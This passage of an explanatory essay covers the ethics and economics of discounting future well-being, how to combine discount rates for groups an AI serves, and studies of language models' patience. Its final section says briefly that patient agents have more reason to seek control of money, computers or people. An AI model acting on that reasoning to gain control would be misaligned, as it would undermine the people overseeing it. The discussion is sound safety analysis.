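Podgorski tests the two explanations with a case of his own. Jekyll needs a painful operation and a pill that will temporarily remove his memories and change his personality. The pain will last one hour if he has the operation first, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. Someone who discounts for weak connections as heavily as McMahan's example suggests should choose the two hours. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one hour, and it is hard to see what Jekyll would gain from the extra hour of pain.

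Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, raises a different problem. Even if each connection has a constant chance of breaking, some kinds break faster than others. Suppose a person loses half of her memory connections and a fifth of her character connections each day, and both kinds matter equally. (The rates are unrealistically fast to keep the numbers simple.) The total weight of her connections after T days is:

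0.5 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.5 × 0.8ᵀ

This falls by 32 percent between day 1 and day 2, and by 28 percent between day 2 and day 3. The memories fade first, so the part that lasts makes up a growing share of what remains. Her discount rate therefore falls with delay, which can make her abandon her plans and pay for trades that leave her worse off. Giving extra weight to the mere fact that she is still the same person doesn't help, because it adds a part that never fades.

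Ahmed's argument assumes that the discounter restarts the same discount curve each day. She could avoid exploitation by becoming more patient over time, but he sees no reason why having lived longer should make her care more about her future. The assumption fits Parfit's account reasonably well, since people keep forming new memories that will also fade. A stronger objection is that changing one's mind isn't always irrational. Podgorski points out that someone who starts to care more about family after having a child could also lose money by trading before and after the change.

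One unwelcome result of discounting for weak connections is that an assistant planning a woman's care would give little weight to the years after she developed severe dementia, when she would depend on other people most. Parfit himself argued that if a future self is in some ways like another person, harming that self through great imprudence is morally wrong, much as harming another person would be.

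### Between people

The case for a zero discount rate looks stronger when the later well-being belongs to someone else, because that person hasn't agreed to the trade. The economist Arthur Pigou thought people undervalue future pleasures because their "telescopic faculty is defective", which makes distant pleasures look smaller. He concluded that governments should protect the interests of people not yet born. In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, the mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination.

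These remarks explain why people might discount by mistake, without proving that discounting is a mistake. Tyler Cowen and Parfit give more of an argument in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They ask readers to imagine learning at twenty-one that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. With ρ at 1 percent a year, a unit of well-being in her time outweighs more than 400 million units 2,000 years later, so the dessert could have been worth it. Nobody would accept that reason for their own death, and people born 2,000 years from now could object in the same way if we discounted their well-being.

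In an earlier essay, Parfit notes that a discount rate of 5 percent makes effects on welfare next year count more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years. He accepts that distance in time often correlates with things that matter, such as uncertainty. But the correlation is rough, so he thinks we should consider those things directly and abandon the discount rate.

This impartiality is not unique to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, though opponents sometimes treat it that way, as the economist William Nordhaus did when he attributed it to the British utilitarian tradition. John Rawls, utilitarianism's most prominent critic in the twentieth century, also rejected pure time preference. So does the philosopher Simon Caney, who argues that being born later doesn't make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing.

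### Duties to those near us

Parents may do more for their own children than for strangers without thinking that strangers matter less in themselves. Mogensen uses this point to answer Caney in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (Many economists write δ for ρ.) The next generation includes our children, the one after it includes our grandchildren, and the family relationship weakens with each generation. If we may give people less weight as that relationship weakens, we may give less weight to later generations.

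Parfit objected that special relationships can't justify discounting grave harms. Mogensen replies that they do affect how strong our reasons against harming someone are. Many people think you may divert a trolley from five people towards one, but your reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your child. He adds that large policies change which people are born. Someone who would not otherwise have existed may not be worse off because of the policy, so it is hard to say that the policy harms them in the usual sense.

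Parfit's other objection is that a constant discount rate eventually brings the weight on our descendants close to zero. We owe some concern even to strangers, so the weight on our descendants should never fall below the weight we give strangers. Suppose strangers have a weight of 0.2, and the extra concern for family starts at 0.8 and halves with each generation. Our children then have a weight of 0.6, our grandchildren 0.4 and our great-grandchildren 0.3, and no later generation falls below 0.2.

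Family ties also connect each of us to only some future people. If you have no relatives in Norway, Norwegians in 2150 are no more distant from you in this sense than Norwegians today. Mogensen thinks this limit matters less for decisions humanity makes together, such as climate policy, because everyone alive now could have a collective reason to favour the nearer generations of their descendants.

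An AI has no descendants, so any reason to favour nearer descendants over later ones would have to come from the people it serves. Acting on that reason seems reasonable for an assistant managing a family's savings. It is harder to justify for a water authority that wants its system to favour the next generation, since the authority would have to show that present residents are entitled to be partial when they share a reservoir with later residents.

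### Excessive sacrifice

If a small loss today brings even a tiny benefit to every later generation, the benefits eventually add up to more than the loss. If ρ is zero, the present generation may therefore have to give up almost everything. The economist Kenneth Arrow found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but thought it wrong to demand such high savings from any one of them. He saw this conflict as a reason to accept some pure time preference.

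A simple model shows how large the demand can be. Suppose all income comes from capital, which earns a constant return i. Let η (eta) measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the well-being that an extra dollar brings, and at η = 2 it reduces it to a quarter. The share of income that maximises total discounted well-being if people save it is:

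(i − ρ) / (η × i)

With i = 4 percent, ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 1, people should save 97.5 percent of their income. Raising ρ to 1.5 percent reduces this to 62.5 percent, which is still far more than any country saves. Keeping ρ at 0.1 percent and raising η to 3 reduces it to 32.5 percent. The extreme saving rate therefore comes partly from setting η = 1. With a higher η, the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer, which removes much of the need to save without giving anyone's well-being less weight.

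Cowen and Parfit answer that if no generation can be required to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should state that limit directly. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also reduces the weight of distant harms that we could prevent with almost no sacrifice. The water authority could follow this advice by giving all residents equal weight and capping how much it raises prices for present customers to protect later ones.

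### What people actually prefer

A third defence appeals to democracy. If most citizens care less about the distant future, perhaps their government should too. Parfit replied that this confuses whether a government should override its citizens with whether the citizens are right to care less. Counting their votes can't answer the second question. Future people also can't vote on the decision, though they will have to live with the result.

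Economists who prefer to estimate ρ from behaviour often use interest rates, which reflect how people save and borrow. But an interest rate alone isn't enough to determine ρ. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, people with ρ = 1.5 percent and η = 2 would require the same return, 5.5 percent, as people with ρ = 0.1 percent and η = 2.7. Savings decisions also mostly concern the savers and their families. A person's impatience deserves more deference when she plans her own retirement than when an authority uses it to decide how much water to leave for other people.

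### The risk that nobody will be there

Human extinction would prevent later benefits from reaching anyone, so an impartial planner can discount for this risk without caring less about later people. Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of the economics of climate change, rejected pure time preference but discounted by 0.1 percent a year for extinction risk, as Mogensen explains. At that rate, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving for 100 years and a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000.

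Economists often use ρ for the yearly risk of extinction as well as for discounting well-being because it comes later, which can hide the difference. Evidence about extinction risk could show that Stern's 0.1 percent is too high or too low, but it has no bearing on Nordhaus's 1.5 percent if that rate expresses how much less later people should count.

A fixed discount rate is also unsuitable for decisions that change the risk of extinction. If each year humanity survives is worth 1 and the annual extinction risk is 0.1 percent, the expected value of the future is about 1,000. Permanently halving the risk raises this to about 2,000. A planner that treated 0.1 percent as a fixed discount rate would miss the whole gain. An AI that could affect such risks should therefore include them in its forecasts.

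### The Ramsey formula

Governments usually compare costs and benefits in money, so they need a rate for discounting consumption as well as one for well-being. The standard formula, named after Ramsey, is:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the social discount rate, the lowest riskless return that makes a public project worth paying for out of present consumption. Consumption includes purchases and goods such as health and leisure. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η is the same measure as in the savings example. The product ηg is the rate at which an extra dollar loses value because people are getting richer.

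The formula follows from multiplying two weights. After t years of growth, people consume e^(gt) times as much as today, so an extra dollar adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much well-being. That well-being itself has weight e^(−ρt). Together they give:

e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

Stern and Nordhaus reached very different conclusions about how quickly to cut carbon emissions, largely because they discounted differently. The table uses values close to theirs, with continuous compounding.

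| | Stern-like | Nordhaus-like |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Social discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Weight of well-being in 100 years | 90% | 22% |
| Well-being from an extra dollar in 100 years, compared with today | 27% | 1.8% |
| Present value of losing $1 million in 100 years | $247,000 | $4,100 |

The first present value is about 60 times the second. Pure time preference accounts for a factor of only about 4, and the different assumptions about growth and η account for the remaining factor of about 15. So someone who agrees with Stern that all generations count equally could still discount money at a fairly high rate, if she expects later people to be much richer.

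That expectation may be wrong for the people affected. Suppose drought makes a farming community 1 percent poorer each year. With Stern's ρ and η = 1, its discount rate is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 percent, so losing $1 in 100 years counts as much as losing about $2.46 today. Tarsney argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* that discount rates are at best a poor proxy for such considerations over the long periods relevant to climate policy.

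An AI objective stated in money needs the full rate r or an equivalent. One stated in well-being should use only ρ and the risk that people won't survive, because the measure of well-being already accounts for money being worth less to richer people. Applying a market rate to well-being counts growth twice. In the Nordhaus-like case, converting the $1 million loss into well-being reduces it to the equivalent of about $18,300 for people at today's level of consumption. Discounting that at 1.5 percent gives the correct $4,100, while discounting it at 5.5 percent gives only $75.

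### What the experts recommend

Moritz Drupp and three colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). They wanted to know why experts disagree about the social discount rate, so they asked separately about ρ, η, future growth and the risk-free interest rate, as well as the rate each expert would recommend.

The median recommendation for r was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. At 2 percent, a loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $135,000 today. The experts disagreed more about pure time preference. Zero was the most common answer, but the median was 0.5 percent and the average 1.1 percent. Most of the experts also recommended a value of r that differed from the one implied by their own answers for the parts of the Ramsey formula.

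So a designer can't treat the 2 percent figure as the experts' view of how much later well-being should count. The survey also measures opinion among people who publish on discounting, and their agreement that a rate is acceptable for public projects doesn't settle the ethical arguments about ρ.

### A zero rate without an end

If the future never ends and ρ is zero, 1 unit of well-being a year and 2 units a year add up to the same infinite total, just as steady rewards do in an endless learning task. A known extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year solves this problem, because the expected totals become 1,000 and 2,000 units. But if the risk is unknown and might be very low, the average chance of survival can fall hyperbolically, as in Sozou's model, which makes both expected totals infinite again.

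Two conditions seem reasonable for ranking endless futures. Equal treatment requires that swapping the well-being of two generations makes a future neither better nor worse. The Pareto condition requires that one future ranks above another if some generation is better off in it and none is worse off.

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans began with other conditions that look harmless. One was that small changes in well-being should make only small differences to a future's value. Another was that if two futures share the same first year, removing that year shouldn't change which future is better. He found that his conditions imply some impatience, although impatience isn't one of them. If a further condition about independence between periods also holds, the value of a future must be a discounted sum with a constant discount factor γ below 1.

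In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that equal treatment and the Pareto condition conflict with continuity, the requirement that very similar futures have similar places in the ranking. In a simple version of the argument, a future has a single benefit of 1 in its first year and nothing afterwards. By equal treatment, moving the benefit to year 100 or year 1,000,000 doesn't change the future's place in the ranking. But the later the benefit comes, the longer the future matches an empty one. If two futures count as similar when they match for long enough, continuity requires the benefit to be worth nothing, which violates the Pareto condition.

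Even if an AI designer drops continuity, no rule that gives every endless future a number can satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto condition, as Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003. Discounting keeps the Pareto condition and gives up equal treatment, while average reward, which some learning algorithms maximise, does the reverse.

The overtaking criterion satisfies both conditions but can't rank every pair of futures. In one version, a future is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total of well-being is never lower. Two units a year therefore beats one. But suppose one plan is better than another by 1 in the first year, worse by 2 in the second, better by 2 in the third, and so on. The difference between their running totals alternates between 1 and −1 forever, so neither plan is at least as good as the other.

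A designer could also compare discounted totals as γ approaches 1, counting them as tied if the difference between them shrinks to zero. Blackwell optimality is similar, but it would rank a benefit this year above the same benefit next year, because the earlier one has the higher discounted total for every γ below 1. The table compares the three standards.

| Choice | Average reward | Overtaking | Difference as γ approaches 1 |
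|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year forever, or 1 a year forever | Prefers 2 | Prefers 2 | Prefers 2 |
| A benefit of 1 this year, or next year | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| 1 a year forever, with or without a disaster in the first year | Tie | Prefers no disaster | Prefers no disaster |
| Plans whose lead alternates between 1 and −1 | Tie | No ranking | Tie |

The last standard handles all four cases, but it can fail to rank two futures if they alternate in being ahead for longer and longer periods.

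The tie in the third row makes average reward unsuitable as an ethical standard, because the tie would remain even if the disaster lasted a million years. Even suffering that recurs forever doesn't affect the average if it becomes rare enough. If it comes in years 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, there are only ten such years in the first billion, and the average loss shrinks towards zero.

Each person lives for a finite time, so one person's suffering does not by itself change the average reward over an infinite future. An AI that maximizes this average could therefore ignore everyone now alive, whereas pure time preference gives too little weight to people in the distant future.

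## Which discount rate should an AI use when it serves many people?

People who share an AI may discount the future at different rates. If the AI adds up what each outcome is worth to each of them, its discount rate falls as the delay grows, even when each person's rate is constant. It can then make a plan for the group and later abandon it, even though no one in the group has changed their mind. Designers can prevent this, but every remedy has a drawback.

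### Two constant rates, one falling rate

Suppose an AI manages a reservoir for two people, one who discounts at 1 percent a year and one who discounts at 7 percent. It gives them equal weight, so its discount function is the average of theirs:

d(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)

Cropper, Freeman and colleagues use this pair of rates in *Declining Discount Rates* to show how such an average behaves. The last column below gives the constant rate that would produce the same average weight.

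| Delay in years | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 1.2% |

At 100 years, the patient person accounts for 99.8 percent of the combined weight. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the long-run result a "dictatorship of the patient".

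The falling rate makes the AI inconsistent over time. It would reject a project that costs 100 units today and returns 103 next year, because it requires a return of about 104. It would plan to accept the same project starting a century from now, because at that distance it requires only about 101. If it applies the same average again once the century has passed, it will reject the project it had planned. Neither person would reverse their decision this way, because the patient one would accept the project at either date and the impatient one would reject it at both.

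### Do people disagree about values or about facts?

The economist Martin Weitzman averaged discount weights in this way in 2001. He had asked 2,160 economists which real interest rate to use for projects that limit climate change, and their answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent. The positive answers roughly follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high rates. Averaging over it gives:

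d(t) = (1 + t/b)^(−a)

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, estimate a at 2.54 and b at 63.08. The implied rate falls from 4.0 percent over one year to 2.4 percent over 100 years and 1.3 percent over 400. If a were 1, the discounting formula would be the ordinary hyperbolic one with k = 1/b.

Freeman and Groom argue that Weitzman's question was ambiguous. Some economists may have read "interest rate" and forecast market returns, while others may have read "climate change" and said how much later generations should count. If the answers express ethical views, asking more economists only measures their disagreement more precisely, and averaging the weights they give the future is defensible, though contentious. If the answers are forecasts, their errors partly cancel, so the group's best estimate is much less uncertain than the spread of answers suggests, and the discount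 rate hardly falls for more distant years.

The forecasts would not have been independent, since the economists read much of the same research. But even if all the answers together contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would be 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under Weitzman's method. The estimated harm from a tonne of carbon is about three times as large under the ethical reading as under the forecasting reading.

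Uncertainty about facts lowers the long-term rate only if it persists. Suppose a new coin toss each year sets the interest rate at 1 or 7 percent. High and low years tend to balance out, so the implied rate stays at 3.96 percent for every delay. If a single toss instead sets the rate permanently, the implied rate falls to 1.7 percent over a century.

An AI should ask people about facts and values separately. If two reservoir users disagree because one expects the city to grow richer, the AI can look for better forecasts. Better forecasts won't help if they disagree about how much their grandchildren should count.

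### How a group becomes present-biased

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give an example of a couple who share everything. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They can each have 10 units of well-being today or 15 tomorrow, and they choose whichever has the higher combined value:

10 + 10 = 20 for today, and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow

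They take the 10 today. If both options come a day later, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that whenever people enjoy the same things equally but have different discount factors, any weighted sum of their values is present-biased. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is exactly 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1.

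If a designer fits one discount function to data from many users, the curve may show present bias even when no user has any. An AI that then tried to protect users from temptation would be correcting a pattern the designer created by pooling their choices.

Jackson and Yariv also note that adding people's values in this way favours patient people. In the reservoir example, both people count equally for benefits today, but the patient person's weights over all future years add up to seven times the other person's. If the AI instead gave both people the same total weight, the implied discount rate would be 6.0 percent over 10 years and 3.1 percent over 100. The designer therefore has to specify what should be equal before "equal weight" determines a discount rate.

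A designer might try to avoid present bias by averaging people's discount factors and using the result as a constant factor. This can lead the AI to reject a plan that everyone prefers. The table, adapted from Jackson and Yariv, shows what three plans are worth to people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Plan (units in periods 1, 2 and 3) | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
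| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose the AI serves only the people with factors of 0 and 1. Both prefer B to A, but an AI that used the average factor of 0.5 would choose A. Jackson and Yariv's main theorem is that, under constant discounting, a smooth rule for scoring shared plans can be time-consistent and never override a unanimous preference only if it uses the discount factor of a single member, or of members who share the same one.

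Voting can leave a group with no stable favourite. If the three people in the table vote on each pair of options, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two votes to one. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose between earlier and later payoffs for others. Sixty participants chose for groups of three whose members had been assigned different discount factors. In one choice, the earlier option paid the members 105, 105 and 80, and the later one paid 32, 144 and 80. When both options were delayed, the earlier one paid 21, 95 and 80, and the later one paid 6, 130 and 80. Someone who maximises the total would take the earlier option in the first case and the later option in the second.

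Three-quarters of the participants showed present bias across such choices, and only one person was consistent. About a third acted as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also cared about equality. Nobody in the experiment waited or had a chance to revise a plan, so the results show how people combine the payoffs of patient and impatient members, but not whether they would go back on a decision they had made for a group.

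### Letting influence shift over time

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that a group can be time consistent without a dictator. They separate three properties that economists often conflate. Time consistency means that the group still prefers its original plan when the time comes to carry it out. Time invariance means that the group ranks plans the same way at every date, when their timing is measured from that date. Stationarity means that, at a single date, adding the same first period to two plans doesn't change which one the group prefers.

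Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes time invariance, which is why they find that such a group must be inconsistent.

Giving up time invariance means letting the members' influence change. If person i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor γᵢ, then after τ periods her weight must be proportional to:

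wᵢ × γᵢ^τ

After one day, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. An immediate 10 is then worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 to the couple, and 15 a day later is worth 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35. The couple calculated the same values the day before, so they keep to their plan. At the reservoir, the patient person's share of influence rises from 50 percent to 65 percent after 10 years and 86 percent after 30.

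The same formula appears in Sozou's model, where a reward's survival is evidence that the risk is low. In a group, though, the passing of time is not evidence that the patient member was right, so that member's growing influence needs another justification.

Millner and Heal tell a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each half. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returned after ten years would see two sisters with equal claims and unequal savings, and would transfer some of Bertha's money to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. A time-consistent planner takes that into account by letting Ada's influence decline over time.

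The argument is weaker when members can't choose for themselves. The formula reduces an impatient person's weight as time passes, whether or not she received more in the early years. If a drought kept the reservoir low for its first decade, she would lose influence without having received the early benefits meant to make up for it.

The twins also show that an AI doesn't always need a common rate. A savings assistant for a couple could keep two accounts and let each person spend from their own. The problem of choosing a common rate arises for things people can't easily divide, such as a reservoir or a household's choice of where to live.

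### The agent that never gets round to work

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning. The objectives may belong to different people, such as a couple who share a household robot, or to one person with competing aims. In the paper's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

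| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. But tomorrow the agent does the same calculation and again decides to play for one more day. It postpones work forever and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Each objective has a constant discount factor and would never cause this on its own.

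Pitis asks whether a better way of combining the objectives could avoid the problem. He starts from four axioms:

- The individual and combined preferences rank uncertain prospects coherently, in the sense that lets us represent them by expected utility.
- Today's preferences about what to do tomorrow agree with tomorrow's preferences.
- If every individual preference is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference.
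- The method works for any set of valid individual preferences, and each of them has some influence.

The economist John Harsanyi proved that coherence and shared indifference together require the combined value to be a weighted sum of the individual values. Coherence and consistency over time require it to also satisfy a Bellman equation, with its own discount factor γ_c.

These two requirements conflict. Take two plans that begin tomorrow, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their values to persons 1 and 2, judged tomorrow. We can discount each person's difference to today and then add them, or add them first and then discount the sum. Both methods must give the same answer:

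w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

Now choose two plans between which person 2 is indifferent and person 1 is not. D₂ is then 0, so γ_c must equal γ₁. Choosing plans between which only person 1 is indifferent shows that γ_c must equal γ₂. If the two people have different discount factors, no value of γ_c will do. (Pitis finds suitable plans by mixing others at random, so the proof needs at least three plans that aren't mixtures of one another.)

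The proof assumes that the weights depend only on the present state. Pitis concludes that the combined reward must instead depend on the past, even if each separate reward does not. After a day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. The agent then starts work, because working forever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68.

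It doesn't need a full record of its history to do this. One extra number yᵢ for each objective is enough, which starts at 1 and which the agent updates at every step:

yᵢ ← yᵢ × γᵢ/γ_c

The agent multiplies each objective's original weight by this number. When the discount factors are constant, the result matches Millner and Heal's shifting weights, and the agent could use a clock instead. It needs to remember more than the time only if the discount factors depend on what happens. The axioms don't determine γ_c. Pitis calls the choice of γ_c a normative question and warns against accepting a value because it seems to work.

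If all the objectives have the same discount factor, developers can simply add them together, and the agent needs no memory. Training a language model on several rewards, each with γ = 1, therefore avoids this problem within a single response.

### Loosening the hold of the first day

A fully consistent agent always follows the preferences it had on its first day. A household robot built this way would serve a couple poorly as their wishes changed, and would serve their children even worse. Pitis therefore proposes two compromises that give up some consistency.

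With N-step commitment, the agent resets every yᵢ to 1 after N steps. The people it serves on the first day lose little, because they care little about the distant future. In the example, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth more to them than the 3.00 from always working, whatever happens afterwards. But each reset erases the record of past play, so the agent plays again every N days, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

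With historical discounting, the old preferences fade gradually. Let m be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long they last. The update becomes:

yᵢ ← m × (yᵢ × γᵢ/γ_c) + (1 − m) × (current weight of objective i)

The agent is fully consistent at m = 1 and starts over every day at m = 0. Pitis tested this in a version of the example where preferences change over the first ten days, until the agent values one day of play in every ten.

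| m | What the agent does | Value judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At m = 0.98, the first day's preferences lose almost nothing, and the later ones prevail after 50 days. A designer has no neutral way to decide how long a delay is fair. The evidence is also limited to one small example, and Pitis leaves a closer study of the method to later work.

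### Who has a say?

All these methods assume that the designer knows whose preferences to combine. Weitzman surveyed economists, who may understand finance better than most people, and a different sample could have produced a different schedule. An AI that learns from clicks also has a skewed sample, because it learns most from its heaviest users.

People who aren't born yet are the largest excluded group. Millner and Heal imagine a nation that discovers oil and must decide how fast to extract it. In practice, the citizens alive at each date will probably decide, based on their own views about how much later generations matter. Each generation restarts the calculation, so the nation's choices are time-invariant but may be inconsistent over time. Millner and Heal predict that nations will behave this way, but they don't endorse it.

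They describe an ethical standard that sums everyone's lifetime well-being, no matter when each person is born. It leaves out present citizens' opinions about how much future people should count. The table shows how much such choices matter for a benefit 50 years away. In this example, present residents discount that benefit at 3 percent a year, while future residents care fully about benefits in their own time and not at all about benefits today.

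| Whose preferences count | Weight today | Weight in 50 years | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present residents only | 1 | 0.22 | 3.0% |
| Future residents too, at half weight | 1 | 0.72 | 0.6% |
| Future residents too, at equal weight | 1 | 1.22 | −0.4% |
| Both equally, each for benefits in their own time | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The rate is negative because the later benefit counts twice, once for the people who enjoy it and again for the present residents who care about them. Leaving out the present residents' concern removes the double counting, but Millner and Heal acknowledge that doing so would be paternalistic if people take pleasure now in expecting their descendants to do well.

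Including future people therefore makes the AI more patient, but it doesn't determine the discount rate by itself, because the designer must still decide how much weight to give them. Giving them less weight because they are born later is a form of pure time preference.

### Averages, medians, votes and public rates

| Method | Consistent over time? | Follows unanimous preferences? |
|---|---|---|
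| Average the discount factors into one constant factor | Yes | Not always |
| Average the members' weights afresh at each date | No | Yes |
| Average them with shifting influence | Yes | Yes, as judged at the start |
| Use the median member's rate | Yes, while the median stays the same | Yes, if tastes differ only in patience |
| Hold a majority vote on each plan | May go round in circles | Yes |
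| Adopt a fixed public rate | Yes | Not always |

The economist Geoffrey Heal has defended the median as a fair way to settle disagreement, because majority voting would produce it. Voting does produce the median if people vote on the rate itself and each prefers rates closer to their own, but not if they vote on whole plans, as the cycle between A, B and C shows. The median also doesn't reflect how far apart people's preferred rates are. If three residents favour 1, 2 and 7 percent, the median is 2 percent, and it would still be 2 percent if the most impatient resident favoured 27 percent.

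A public rate doesn't depend on who happens to use the system, and outsiders can check whether the AI follows it. But officials have to choose the rate, and expert opinion leaves them a wide choice. Drupp et al. (2015) surveyed experts and report an interval of 1 to 3 percent. US guidance from 2003 recommended calculating with both 3 and 7 percent. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $52,000 today at 3 percent and $1,150 at 7 percent. Both rates are for money, so they don't apply directly to well-being.

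Some governments have adopted discount rates that fall with the time horizon, which can again lead to plans being reversed later. The French schedule of 2005, as Cropper and colleagues describe it, used 4 percent for the first 30 years and 2 percent afterwards. A one-year investment with a return of 3 percent would pass if it began 40 years from now, but it would fail if officials still applied the same schedule when that year arrived. An AI could avoid this by tying the lower rate to calendar dates, or by lowering its near-term rate as it learns that the low forecasts were right.

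The case for shifting influence is strongest in a fixed group that shares something indivisible, provided that the impatient members actually receive more at the start. When membership changes, as it does at the reservoir, later residents have no reason to accept weights that earlier ones chose for them. A water authority would do better to set a constant rate openly, apply it to everyone, and review it regularly.

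## How patient are current AI models, and is a patient AI more dangerous?

Researchers have measured the patience of language models mainly by asking them to choose between hypothetical sums of money now and later. Depending on the model and the method, the answers imply far more or far less patience than people show, or are too erratic for any discount function to describe. Patience matters for safety because gaining control of money, computers or people usually requires a sacrifice first and brings benefits later. A patient agent therefore has more reason to seek control than an impatient one with the same reward function, and some researchers propose keeping AI agents short-sighted.

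### Hypothetical money

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists use on people. Each question offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay. The answers imply a value of k in the hyperbolic formula, measured here per day. Qwen3 is a family of openly available models, and its 4B and 8B versions have about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

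| Who answered | k per day | Present value of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | $10 |
| Human control group | 0.013 | $17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $63 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $63 |

On this test, the models discounted much less steeply than people, but a second method gave the opposite result. The researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed, then varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model's choice changed. The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, so both looked more impatient than the human controls. The larger model's figure is less reliable because its choice changed on only 8 of the 27 questions.

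Asking the models to reason step by step affected the two sizes differently. The smaller model's choice changed on 10 questions instead of 26, because it often took the immediate money whatever the alternative, even preferring $31 today to $620 in a week. The larger model's choice changed on 12 questions instead of 8, which suggests that its choices depended more on the sums, though its median discount rate, k, fell only slightly.

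The larger model became very patient when the researchers told it to answer as a heroin user and to reason first. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, and one of its answers gave the reason that waiting might help its recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Real heroin users are less patient than other people, so the model seems to have imitated advice about recovery more than the behaviour of drug users.

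Other studies have also found different results. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do, over delays from one month to 50 years. The models and questions differ from those in the 2026 study, so the contrast doesn't show that models have become more patient.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for a more basic sign of discounting, which is requiring a larger premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer waits, even when it reasoned before answering, like a person who would want $120 in a month to give up $100 today, but only $110 if the wait were a year. Qwen3-8B required more for longer waits, but it discounted short delays only weakly.

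*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports more orderly results. The experiment asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, then estimated the delayed amount each model would value the same as the immediate $1,000. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. But the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve, so it can't show how common orderly discounting is.

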